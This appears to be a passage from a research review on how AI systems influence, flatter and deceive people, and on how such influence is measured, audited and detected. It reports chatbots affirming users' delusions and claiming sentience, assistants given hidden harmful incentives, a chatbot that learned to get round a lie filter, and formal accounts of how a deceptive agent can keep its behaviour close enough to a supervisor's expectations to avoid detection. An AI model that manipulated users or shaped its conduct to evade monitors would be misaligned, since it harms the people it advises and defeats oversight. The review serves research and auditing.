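*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar result with a slightly different model. The bot generates examples as though the user's stated hypothesis were true, and the user treats them as independent evidence. On average, her probability for each hypothesis does not change, because the examples contain no information about the world. But each user grows more confident in some hypothesis. A group that began undecided between two answers would end up split in half, with each half nearly certain of a different answer.

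They tested this prediction on 557 people with a puzzle about number sequences. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and received further sequences from a chatbot over three rounds. The rule was simply that all the numbers were even. People who guessed "increases by two" could see 8-10-12 and feel confirmed. The discovery rates were:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
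|---|---|
| At random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| With an instruction to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instruction (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

The unmodified chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. The difference between confirming and contradicting a guess was not statistically significant, so the clearest benefit came from evidence that ignored the guess. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition), so the confidence comparisons are less certain.

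The strongest evidence against a general drift to extremes comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants faced decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with a chatbot while others decided without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

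A version prompted to be more sycophantic reduced this convergence, but even it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn something from the advice and allow for the amount of sycophancy they are used to. Less frequent users of AI converged less, as one would expect if they were more naive about it.

These findings are compatible with the Bayesian model. At moderate sycophancy rates, even a naive user often learns the truth, because many of the bot's replies are still informative. The participants also had only one short conversation per decision, whereas a spiral requires many rounds in which earlier replies shape later questions. An outcome that affected one user in a thousand would barely change an average over 1,500 people. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer harm from a count of agreeable replies.

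### Chat logs from people who spiralled

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain and had a language model apply them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, including summaries that affirmed what the user had said.

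The logs contain the kind of loop that Chandra and colleagues describe, but also much that their model leaves out. The model's bot only supports one of two existing answers, while the real chatbots embellished. They attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The model also leaves out emotional attachment. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long on average.

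Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and made up of people willing to report harm. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the 70% figure whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than those whose users were fine. The language model's labels agreed only moderately with human ones, and poorly for some codes.

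Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 such users to ask who was influencing whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from earlier messages that did, whose influence fades over time. Including the chatbot's influence on the user made the predictions significantly better, which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echoed beliefs that would have developed anyway. The four paths of influence differed in strength and duration:

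| Path | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Turns until half the influence fades |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.5 | 0.81 |
| User to their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.52 |

A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with itself contributed most to sustaining delusions. Chandra and colleagues' bot lacks this tendency because it responds only to the user's latest opinion. If the user changed her mind, it would immediately support her new view, while a real chatbot might keep defending the old one.

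Mehta and colleagues caution that predicting later messages does not prove causation, because something outside the conversation could affect what both sides write. An experiment could settle this, but inducing delusions would be unethical. The study's labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

Tests with simulated users give similar results. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that language models could correctly criticise a delusional claim presented by itself, but affirmed the same claim in conversation. Models told to be honest pushed back somewhat, but returned to affirming the claim within a few turns. Luthra suspects that the models follow their own earlier replies, though the experiments did not test this. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), longer runs of emotionally validating replies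 tended to be followed by weaker safety responses (correlation about −0.33).

Starting a new conversation might break this pattern, but users can carry it into the next one. One person in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several new conversations.

None of this establishes how common spirals are. The news site The Decoder makes a similar point about the Bayesian model, and adds that it reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis, which suggests that some people are much more vulnerable than others. In the simulations, by contrast, all users of a given type are identical, and which of them spiral depends only on chance.

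### Detecting a spiral and getting out of it

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a user who tends to drift back towards her usual view when left alone. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the delusional view, so that 0 means undecided. In the simplest version, with no prior leaning either way,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - 2r\sinh x,$$

where $r$ is the rate at which she would switch between the two views unaided. The gain $a$ is the product of how strongly the bot echoes her and how much she responds to flattery. If $a$ is below $2r$, she returns to being undecided. Above that threshold, she settles on one side or the other. With $r = 0.5$, a gain of 1.5 holds her at about 83% confidence, and a gain of 3 at about 94%.

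The user in Ghosh and colleagues' model can escape the loop if she gets strong enough evidence from outside it, whereas Chandra and colleagues' user has no source except the bot. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that an informed user barely responds to flattery, so the loop disappears almost by definition. The earlier simulations and the experience of Torres and Brooks don't justify such a hopeful assumption, and Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equations to data from people.

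These models suggest that users could test a chatbot themselves by starting several separate conversations without a firm view, leaning slightly in a different direction each time, and seeing whether the bot's evidence changes to match. This would expose even a sycophantic bot that never says anything false. Checking its facts one by one would miss such a bot.

Developers can run longer tests, such as Spiral-Bench. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes this test, in which one language model plays a user for 20 turns and another grades each of the chatbot's replies for features such as pushback, escalation and sycophancy. Mehta and colleagues argue that such tests should also measure whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. They recommend replaying real conversations or training simulated users on them, because otherwise the results depend on the designers' assumptions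 about how people behave.

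## Models of human response learned from data

In most of the earlier cases, the designers made up the response model, deciding, say, how strongly a left-leaning reader reacts to a right-wing post. Researchers can also estimate the model from records of what people do. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted neural networks to people's choices in three simple tasks. They then trained a second program to steer people's choices in these tasks and tested it on new people.

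### A network that predicts the next choice

The fitted network, which they call the learner model, is recurrent: it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. At trial $t$ it combines its last state $x_{t-1}$ with the person's previous action $a_{t-1}$, the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed, and what the person now sees, $o_t$:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t).$$

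From $x_t$ it computes a probability $\pi_t(a)$ for each possible next action. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_n \sum_t \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

over all people $n$ and trials $t$, which is small when the network gave high probabilities to what people actually did. The internal state held at most 10 numbers, and the training data came only from people doing the ordinary version of each task.

The second program, the adversary, learned by reinforcement learning against the finished network, because training it on people would have taken far too many trials. In two of the tasks, the adversary could observe the network's internal state. When a real person took part, the network no longer made choices and only updated $x_t$ from the person's choices. Its state then served as a running estimate of the user's unobservable state, like the belief in a POMDP.

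### Rewards that people never see

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it earned reward whenever the person picked a target square fixed in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not always reward the target and never reward the other square.

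This limit applies to the rewards that the adversary assigns, and people saw only the outcome of the square they chose. If someone picks the target 80% of the time while the adversary assigns all 50 rewards, they will collect about 20 of the target's 25 rewards and about 5 of the other square's 25.

The trained adversary rewarded the target steadily at first and then less often, and it used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and return to the target. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

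The network had learned from 484 people. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, significantly more than half. Like the chatbot that reports only true evidence, the adversary showed people nothing false. It influenced them by controlling which facts they saw. Showing the outcomes of both squares after each choice would remove this means of influence.

Even a simple reward schedule can raise the share of choices that go to the target above half, the natural comparison. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019), who devised the task, simulated a schedule that put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other square's at the end. A simulated player chose the target 55% of the time.

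### Mistakes and trust

The second task had 350 trials. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, which appeared in 90% of trials, and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people made more mistakes, but spread them out, since a cluster would have made people more alert. The 139 participants who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among the 770 who saw the shapes in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 errors or more, which may have removed some of the people the adversary affected most. Even so, the result suggests that a system can influence people it does not observe, if it has a good model of how people in general respond.

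The third task is a game of trust. In each of 10 rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and sends any amount to the adversary, which plays the trustee. The experimenter triples what was sent, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

One version of the adversary maximised its own earnings. Repaying costs it money in the current round and can benefit it only by raising later investments. As the trustee, it receives 3 units for each unit invested, so repaying one more unit is worthwhile if that raises later investments by more than a third of a unit in total, assuming it keeps the proceeds. The adversary repaid generously in early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round, when there were no future investments to gain.

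A second version, trained against the same network, aimed to leave both players with equal earnings. If the investor sends $x$, the two come out equal in that round when the trustee repays $r$ such that

$$20 - x + r = 3x - r, \qquad \text{so } r = 2x - 10.$$

An investor who invests less than 5 ends up with more than the trustee, even if the trustee repays nothing. This adversary therefore also repaid generously at first, to encourage larger investments that it could then share equally.

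Both versions did significantly better at their own aims than a trustee who repaid at random. For the selfish version, this is a weak test of influence. Random repayments return half of the money on average, so a trustee could earn more just by repaying less, without changing what the investor does. A comparison with a trustee who always repaid the same small share would have better separated the effect of influencing the investor from the effect of repaying less.

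### Drivers who stop giving way

People may also respond differently as they gain experience with the system. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with a simulated self-driving car whose objective was to slow down a human driver without crashing. The car used a common response model, in which the driver always reacts so as to maximize their own score. If the car pulls in front, the model predicts that the driver will brake.

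Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to give way or pass. Everyone met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Many gave way at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car significantly more often and the drivers got significantly further along the road. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they were probably not just getting better at the simulator. At the roundabout, online participants rarely gave way even at the start, and their choices did not change significantly.

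To represent this change, Sagheb and colleagues use two hidden variables. The fast variable $z$ is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The slow variable $\phi$ is the rule by which the driver moves from one strategy to another. With $s$ for the positions of the cars, $a_R$ for the robot's action and $a_H$ for the human's, the model is:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$
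$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$
$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The first line gives the driver's action, the second their next strategy and the third their next rule. Earlier models of influence include only the first two lines, so $\phi$ never changes. The robot can see $s$ but has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from the driver's behaviour, as in a POMDP.

In one simulation, drivers gave way until the car had pulled in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. They then became assertive, and went back to giving way only after a crash. Drivers would stop giving way to a car that pulled in every time after the fourth encounter, but a car that pulled in every second time would never trigger the change. Over 100 encounters, a car that planned with both variables slowed these drivers more and had fewer collisions than one with the fixed model.

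Sagheb and colleagues class the DR-MDP, which has a reward function for each cognitive state, among the models in which users change by a fixed rule. This classification seems to depend on what modellers include in the state. A DR-MDP could include $\phi$ in the user's cognitive state, although the paper that introduced DR-MDPs does not discuss drivers who see through a trick.

### Influence that depends on being unpredictable

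The framework also performed well with people. Twenty drivers met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car that modelled both variables slowed them more than the car with the fixed model did, with or without random noise added to the fixed-model car's driving. Participants also found the car that modelled both variables harder to predict and reported changing their own driving more in response to it. These differences are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests appear to treat the 600 encounters with each car in each setting as separate observations, although they came from only 20 people.

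A drone experiment used a simpler approximation of the framework. Eleven people repeatedly crossed a room while a drone tried to cross their path first. Here $z$ stood for what the person wanted and $\phi$ for the person's estimate of what the drone wanted, a small step towards a target who reasons about the influencer's motives. The drone's objective included a bonus,

$$\lambda H(\phi^{t+1}),$$

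where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The drone therefore earned reward for keeping people unsure of its aims. In practice, it switched at random between bold and cautious crossings, and it spent less time backing away from people than a drone with the fixed model.

This complicates the question of covertness, because the drivers knew they were reacting to the car but could not anticipate its influence well enough to plan around it. An auditor who asked only whether people noticed the influence would miss how it worked. The prediction test for covertness would detect the influence, especially if the auditor repeated the test as people gained experience.

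Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in the person's policy that raises the robot's reward. They don't require the influence to be covert or harmful, so their definition covers both a car that keeps a reckless driver to a safe speed and one that bullies a careful driver.

### Predicting a change of belief

A chatbot's actions and a person's replies are harder to describe than lane changes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tests whether language models can serve as ready-made models of how people respond in conversation. In its experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Before and after a conversation of 5 to 10 turns, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

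The study randomly assigned participants to six conditions. The chatbot had a hidden incentive that was harmful (such as promoting unnecessary spending), one that was prosocial (such as pointing out cheaper options), or none, and it either did or did not use the participant's personal profile. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the incentive was harmful. Another 115 people talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, and their ratings moved by almost the same amount.

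Four language models then predicted each person's final rating from the statement, the initial rating and the full conversation. Some predictions also used a profile that included age, income, personality and moral values. The table compares predicted and actual changes. A positive bias means the predicted changes were too high on average.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Average error, no profile | Average error, with profile | Bias, no profile |
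|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 15.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 15.6 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 15.3 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the models have some predictive ability, but their errors are large. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the change. Without profiles, only GPT-4o clearly improved on that. Average error favours predicting no change, though, because many people hardly changed their ratings. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

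According to the paper's abstract, the models systematically underestimate how far people's beliefs move, but in the results, Llama and Gemini overpredicted the change. An average bias near zero could also hide underestimates, because predicting too small a rise for some people and too small a fall for others produces errors that cancel out.

The task is easier than forecasting in one respect, because the models' input included the whole conversation, even replies in which people may have said they had changed their minds. A developer testing a chatbot before release would also have to predict those replies.

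Even this moderate accuracy was better than that of existing tests for manipulative language. On the same conversations, measures of deception, manipulation tactics and unethical strategies had almost no correlation with the size of the change. A general rating of persuasiveness did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14. Those tests may measure propensity (how often a system uses manipulative techniques), but they are poor measures of efficacy (how far people change as a result). An evaluator would have to measure the two separately.

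### Memory, adaptation and individual differences

A fourth way to model the person's past is to represent forgetting explicitly. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a user who makes sensible decisions from a memory that decays over time. An assistant that knows how the decay works can estimate a particular user's memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps in a maze. It could then decide whether a reminder is enough or the user needs direct advice. Zhu and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

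| Work | Memory of the past | Adaptation | Individual differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | A few numbers that the network learns to update | Only patterns found in the training data | One network for everyone, which distinguishes people by their choices |
| Sagheb and colleagues | The robot's estimates of $z$ and $\phi$ | Explicit, through changes in $\phi$ | Separate estimates for each person |
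| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | The text of one conversation | None between conversations | An optional profile |
| Zhu and colleagues | Explicit, with decay | Beliefs change, but the memory limit is fixed | A memory limit estimated for each person |

Dezfouli and colleagues' network needs the fewest assumptions about psychology, but the numbers in its internal state have no labels to show whether they stand for trust, boredom or habit, so the researchers had to work out the adversary's tactics from simulations. The variables $z$ and $\phi$ are easier to interpret, but designers have to decide which strategies and rules a driver might have, and the calculations soon become impractical as they add more variables or people.

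Adding a profile raised DeepSeek's correlation only from 0.38 to 0.42 and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. The adversary in the task with the squares adjusted to each person using only their choices. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that withholding personal details from a system would not necessarily prevent it from tailoring its influence. The chatbots that learned to recognise susceptible users over two turns of conversation are further evidence of this.

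### Errors in a learned response model

A fitted model may be accurate in ordinary use but fail once an agent exploits it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their networks on people who faced no adversary. The adversary then created sequences of events that were rare or absent in those data, so the network had little basis for predicting how people would respond to them. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift.

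Searching for the most effective influence makes the network's errors a bigger problem, because the adversary looks for situations in which the network predicts a strong response, and some of those predictions will be mistakes. In the task with the squares, the adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed, which could also explain the gap.

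Using a model of the wrong kind of learner costs much more. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a network fitted to Q-learners, simulated players that learn by Q-learning as the news recommender did. They then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows how often each network chose the target:

| Adversary trained for | Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people |
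|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar. A schedule designed for a Q-learner and fixed in advance led it to choose the target 64% of the time. The simple schedule achieved 55%, and one designed for a different theory of choice only 53%. They then launched a competition to find out which approach works best on real people, which had 3,521 participants according to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that designs based on quantitative models were the most successful, and they propose comparing theories of choice by how well they can be used to shape behaviour.

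Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce errors. They also suggest collecting data on how people respond to the adversary, refitting the network and repeating the process. They expect this to converge in many cases, but did not test it. For a system that affects people's health or money, collecting this data would expose people to the influence under study.

### The same estimate for protection and for influence

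Suppose a company wants to know how far a planned policy $\pi$ would shift its users' beliefs or habits. With a response model $M$, an auditor could estimate the expected change,

$$E_M[\Delta \mid \pi],$$

and advise against the policy if the harmful change is too large. Someone who wanted to change people could use the same estimate to look for the policy that makes it largest. The trust game is a small demonstration, since the selfish and the fair adversary learned from the same network and differed only in their reward.

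An error in $M$ usually makes an influencer's effect weaker than planned, and an influencer with live users can detect this by watching what they do. An error can also hide harm from an auditor, as in the simulated study of preference shifts, where the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was too favourable. An outside auditor usually can't run the policy on people to check. The company is therefore likely to have the better response model, unless it has to share its data.

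The planned release of conversations and belief ratings from *The Hidden Puppet Master* would let others test its results and build better warning systems, but anyone could also use the data to fit a model of what changes people's minds. An intermediate option is to let approved auditors submit a system for testing and receive only average effects, without access to the model or its predictions about individuals. This would make the estimates harder to use as a training signal, though repeated tests would still reveal something about which policies change people's minds.

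Using a predictor in training can be risky even when the developer means well. If a chatbot is penalised whenever the predictor predicts a harmful change of belief, it could learn to change beliefs in ways the predictor does not detect, much as the booking chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips when a filter removed its lies. The developer would have a better chance of noticing this if they kept one predictor out of training and checked it against new measurements on people.

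## A target who watches for deception

A target who suspects an AI adviser of serving someone else's interests can compare its advice with what an honest adviser would say. If the AI's behaviour departs too far from the target's expectations, the target will detect the deception. Staying covert therefore constrains the AI's policy, and researchers can measure how tight that constraint is.

### Staying close to what the target expects

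*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies an MDP with a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor gives the agent a reference policy and sees which states the agent passes through, but not its actions. The agent may have a different goal. Its behaviour is plausible if its paths have nearly the same probabilities as paths under the reference policy.

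If the reference policy is what a target expects of an honest partner, one can call an influencer's policy $\pi$ covert, up to a tolerance $\kappa$, when

$$D(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{honest}}) \leq \kappa.$$

$P_\pi$ gives the probability of everything the target might observe under $\pi$, and $P_{\text{honest}}$ gives the same for an honest partner. $D$ is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

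$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the influencer sometimes does something that an honest partner never would. *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* (2023) explains that it equals the expected log-likelihood ratio, which is the average weight of evidence against the influencer that its behaviour provides.

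### How much evidence a bias leaves

Suppose an adviser recommends product A or product B in each message, and an honest adviser would choose A half the time. A biased one chooses A 60% of the time. Each recommendation of A is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely to come from the biased adviser, so it multiplies the odds of bias by 1.2. Each recommendation of B multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ten typical messages from the biased adviser contain six As and four Bs, which raise the odds by a factor of only $1.2^6 \times 0.8^4 = 1.22$. The relative entropy per message is

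$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 = 0.0201.$$

A target who wants 20-to-1 evidence needs a total of $\ln 20$, or about 3.00. Dividing this by the relative entropy gives the number of messages it takes on average:

| How often the adviser recommends A | Relative entropy per message | Messages for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0050 | 598 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 149 |
| 70% | 0.0823 | 36 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 8 |

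Halving a small bias roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. Even evidence that favors bias by 20 to 1 may not be enough. Someone who initially thinks that one adviser in 100 is biased would put the chance of bias at only 17% after 149 typical messages.

With few messages, the target must either accuse many honest advisers or miss many biased ones. After ten messages, the best test for a 60% bias is to suspect any adviser who has recommended A at least six times. This test wrongly accuses 38% of honest advisers and misses 37% of biased ones. For a 90% bias, the best cut-off is eight, and the error rates are 5% and 7%. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies to a supervisor looking for deception, implies that the two error rates of any test add up to at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-D}$, where $D$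 is calculated over everything the target has seen.

The target does much better over unlimited time. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a controller that sends instructions to a machine that may not follow them. The controller eventually detects any fixed deviation that changes how often one observed state follows another, and its errors shrink exponentially at a rate that depends on relative entropy. But it never detects a deviation that lowers its reward without changing those frequencies. Detection therefore depends on what the target can observe as well as how long they watch. For example, a customer who sees recommendations and learns how the products turned out can detect more kinds of bias than one who sees only the recommendations.

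A target can also choose what behaviour to expect. In an example from Karabag and colleagues, one reference policy lets the agent reach its own goal by obeying, while another leaves it no plausible way to deviate. A rule that advisers must label every sponsored recommendation works like the second policy, because a single unlabelled one proves a breach. Questions with a clear answer also make deviations easier to detect. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the two-option formula to find how far an AI adviser must depart from its usual behaviour before it stops favouring the same option. If an honest adviser would recommend B 99% of the time, one that splits its recommendations evenly produces a relative entropy of 1.61 per message, and two messages are enough for 20-to-1 evidence.

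An auditor can collect evidence faster than a single user. Fifteen users with ten messages each provide 150 messages, about as many as are needed to detect a 60% bias. This works only if the users received similar treatment. If 2% of users get the biased advice and the rest get honest advice, the overall rate is 50.2%, and an auditor pooling all users would need about 370,000 messages. Auditors therefore have reason to examine vulnerable groups separately.

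### When each side models the other

These calculations assume that the target knows what honest and biased advisers would do. An influencer that predicts how the target will interpret its behaviour is harder to deal with. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended the POMDP to such cases. In its interactive POMDP, an agent keeps beliefs about the world and about the other agent, which may itself have beliefs about the first.

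To make this computable, the nesting has to stop somewhere. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the states that agent $i$ considers at level $l$ as

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}, \qquad IS_{i,0} = S,$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{j,l-1}$ is the set of possible models of agent $j$, one level shallower. An agent at level 2 can think about what a level-1 partner believes, but it has no model of a partner at its own level or above.

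In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) call this level the "depth of mentalising". In their numbering, an agent of depth −1 follows a fixed rule without modelling anyone. An agent of depth 0 tries to infer which fixed rule its partner follows. An agent of depth 1 simulates a depth-0 partner, including how each of its own actions would change that partner's beliefs.

A shallower agent can reason flawlessly and still be deceived, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations the agent considers. If the true explanation is missing, the agent becomes confident in a false one. The informed user who sometimes spiralled with a sycophantic chatbot was better off, because she had considered that the bot might be sycophantic.

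Alon and colleagues show this with an ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The depth-0 receiver assumes the sender is one of two kinds. One kind bargains, raising its offers after rejections until it reaches a limit, so the receiver benefits from rejecting its early offers. The other makes offers at random, so the receiver may as well accept every offer.

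A depth-1 sender gains if the receiver mistakes it for a random one. The receiver is prone to this mistake because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a long run of stingy offers is as likely as any other run of the same length. In the simulations, the receiver thought throughout that the sender was random. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's limit.

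This meets all four of Alon and colleagues' conditions for deception: the deceiver gains, the target believes something false, the target acts against their own interests because of that belief, and the target does not detect the deception.

### Responding to behaviour one cannot explain

The receiver cannot work out what the deeper sender is doing, but it can notice that no explanation it has fits. Alon and colleagues add two checks to the receiver's ordinary reasoning, and apply them to each type of sender it knows:

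1. **Typical behaviour.** Do the offers look like those this type would make? If each action is independent of the last, the receiver compares how often each one occurred with how often it should have. If actions depend on earlier ones, it simulates 200 sequences for the type and compresses them with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so the receiver checks whether the real sequence shrinks about as much as the simulated ones.
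2. **Total reward.** Has the receiver earned roughly what it would expect to earn with this type? A random sender offers half the money on average, so a receiver who has accepted every offer and earned far less has reason to doubt that the sender is random.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver concludes that the sender is outside its model and stops trying to predict them. In the ultimatum game, it then rejects every further offer. This is a grim trigger, like the betting app's threat to withdraw its tips for good, but here the potential victim makes the threat. Carrying it out hurts the receiver too, but a sender that can simulate the receiver knows the threat is real and has a reason to behave better.

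One setting of the checks cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, but the receiver's earnings improved less reliably. An exploited receiver earns about 0.1 per round. Against a sender willing to settle for a tenth of the money, the receiver earned more than 0.1 with most settings and twice that with the best. Against a sender that insisted on half, bargaining usually broke down early and the receiver earned less than 0.1, except with the loosest setting. The sender also lost heavily, so the gap between them narrowed partly because both were worse off.

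Alon and colleagues also tested a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A row player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and a column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. A depth-1 row player deceived a depth-0 column player, but a depth-2 column player saw through the bluff and exploited it. With the typical-behaviour check, the row player noticed that this opponent was not acting as expected. It switched to the move with the best worst-case payoff, which amounted to playing honestly, and both players then earned 0. Rejecting all contact would have made no sense in this game, so the right response to a mismatch depends on what the players can gain from each other.

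The main weakness is false alarms. When the sender was random, a receiver with strict settings almost always came to treat it as a deceiver. With the loosest settings, this still happened in up to half of the games, and the receiver's average earnings fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. No single setting worked best against all senders. An innocent mistake, an unusually generous partner or an error in the receiver's own model can also trigger the checks. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded one and, where the players can communicate, warning the sender before retaliating.

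All the players were simulated, and their payoffs were much simpler than a chatbot user's. A user who abandoned a chatbot at the first odd reply would lose a lot of good advice. The threat of leaving would deter the company only if it lost more from that user's departure than it gained from the influence.

Another approach is to include lying in the target's model from the start. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues) adds a misinformation action, which changes what another agent sees when it investigates a fact, but not the fact itself. An agent can then plan which claims to check. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of agents and actions, and Fritzen and colleagues have not yet tested the method.

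### Detectors that read the conversation

A second AI system could do the watching on the user's behalf. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested this with AI assistants advising simulated users on eight kinds of decision. One assistant in five had instructions to steer the user towards a choice that contradicted the user's goals. A language model then summarised what each speaker was trying to achieve and judged whether the assistant was manipulative, either with a yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10. For each kind of decision there were 184 malicious assistants and 815 benign ones:

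| Decision | Malicious assistants caught, yes/no | Malicious assistants caught, score | Benign assistants flagged, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine choices | 21% | 86% | 0.7% |
| Travel | 24% | 84% | 0.6% |
| Technology and privacy | 29% | 74% | 0% |
| Social relationships | 19% | 81% | 2.3% |
| Work | 18% | 76% | 2.0% |
| Ethical dilemmas | 33% | 85% | 7.4% |
| Money | 52% | 83% | 1.0% |
| Major life decisions | 18% | 70% | 1.8% |

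The yes/no question produced almost no false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious assistants. Scoring reduced the misses to 20%. Pi and colleagues set the threshold for manipulation at a score of 2 because it worked best, so it might work less well on new conversations. They suggest that manipulation is easiest to detect in financial advice because misleading investment claims are relatively explicit, but financial advice stood out only with the yes/no question. The high rate of false alarms in ethical dilemmas makes sense, because an honest adviser may also warn someone about the risks of reporting misconduct at work.

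The detector's false alarm rate averages 2% with scoring, but about 96% of its alarms would be false if one assistant in 1,000 were malicious instead of one in five. About nine in ten alarms from the yes/no version would still be false, and that version would miss most of the malicious assistants.

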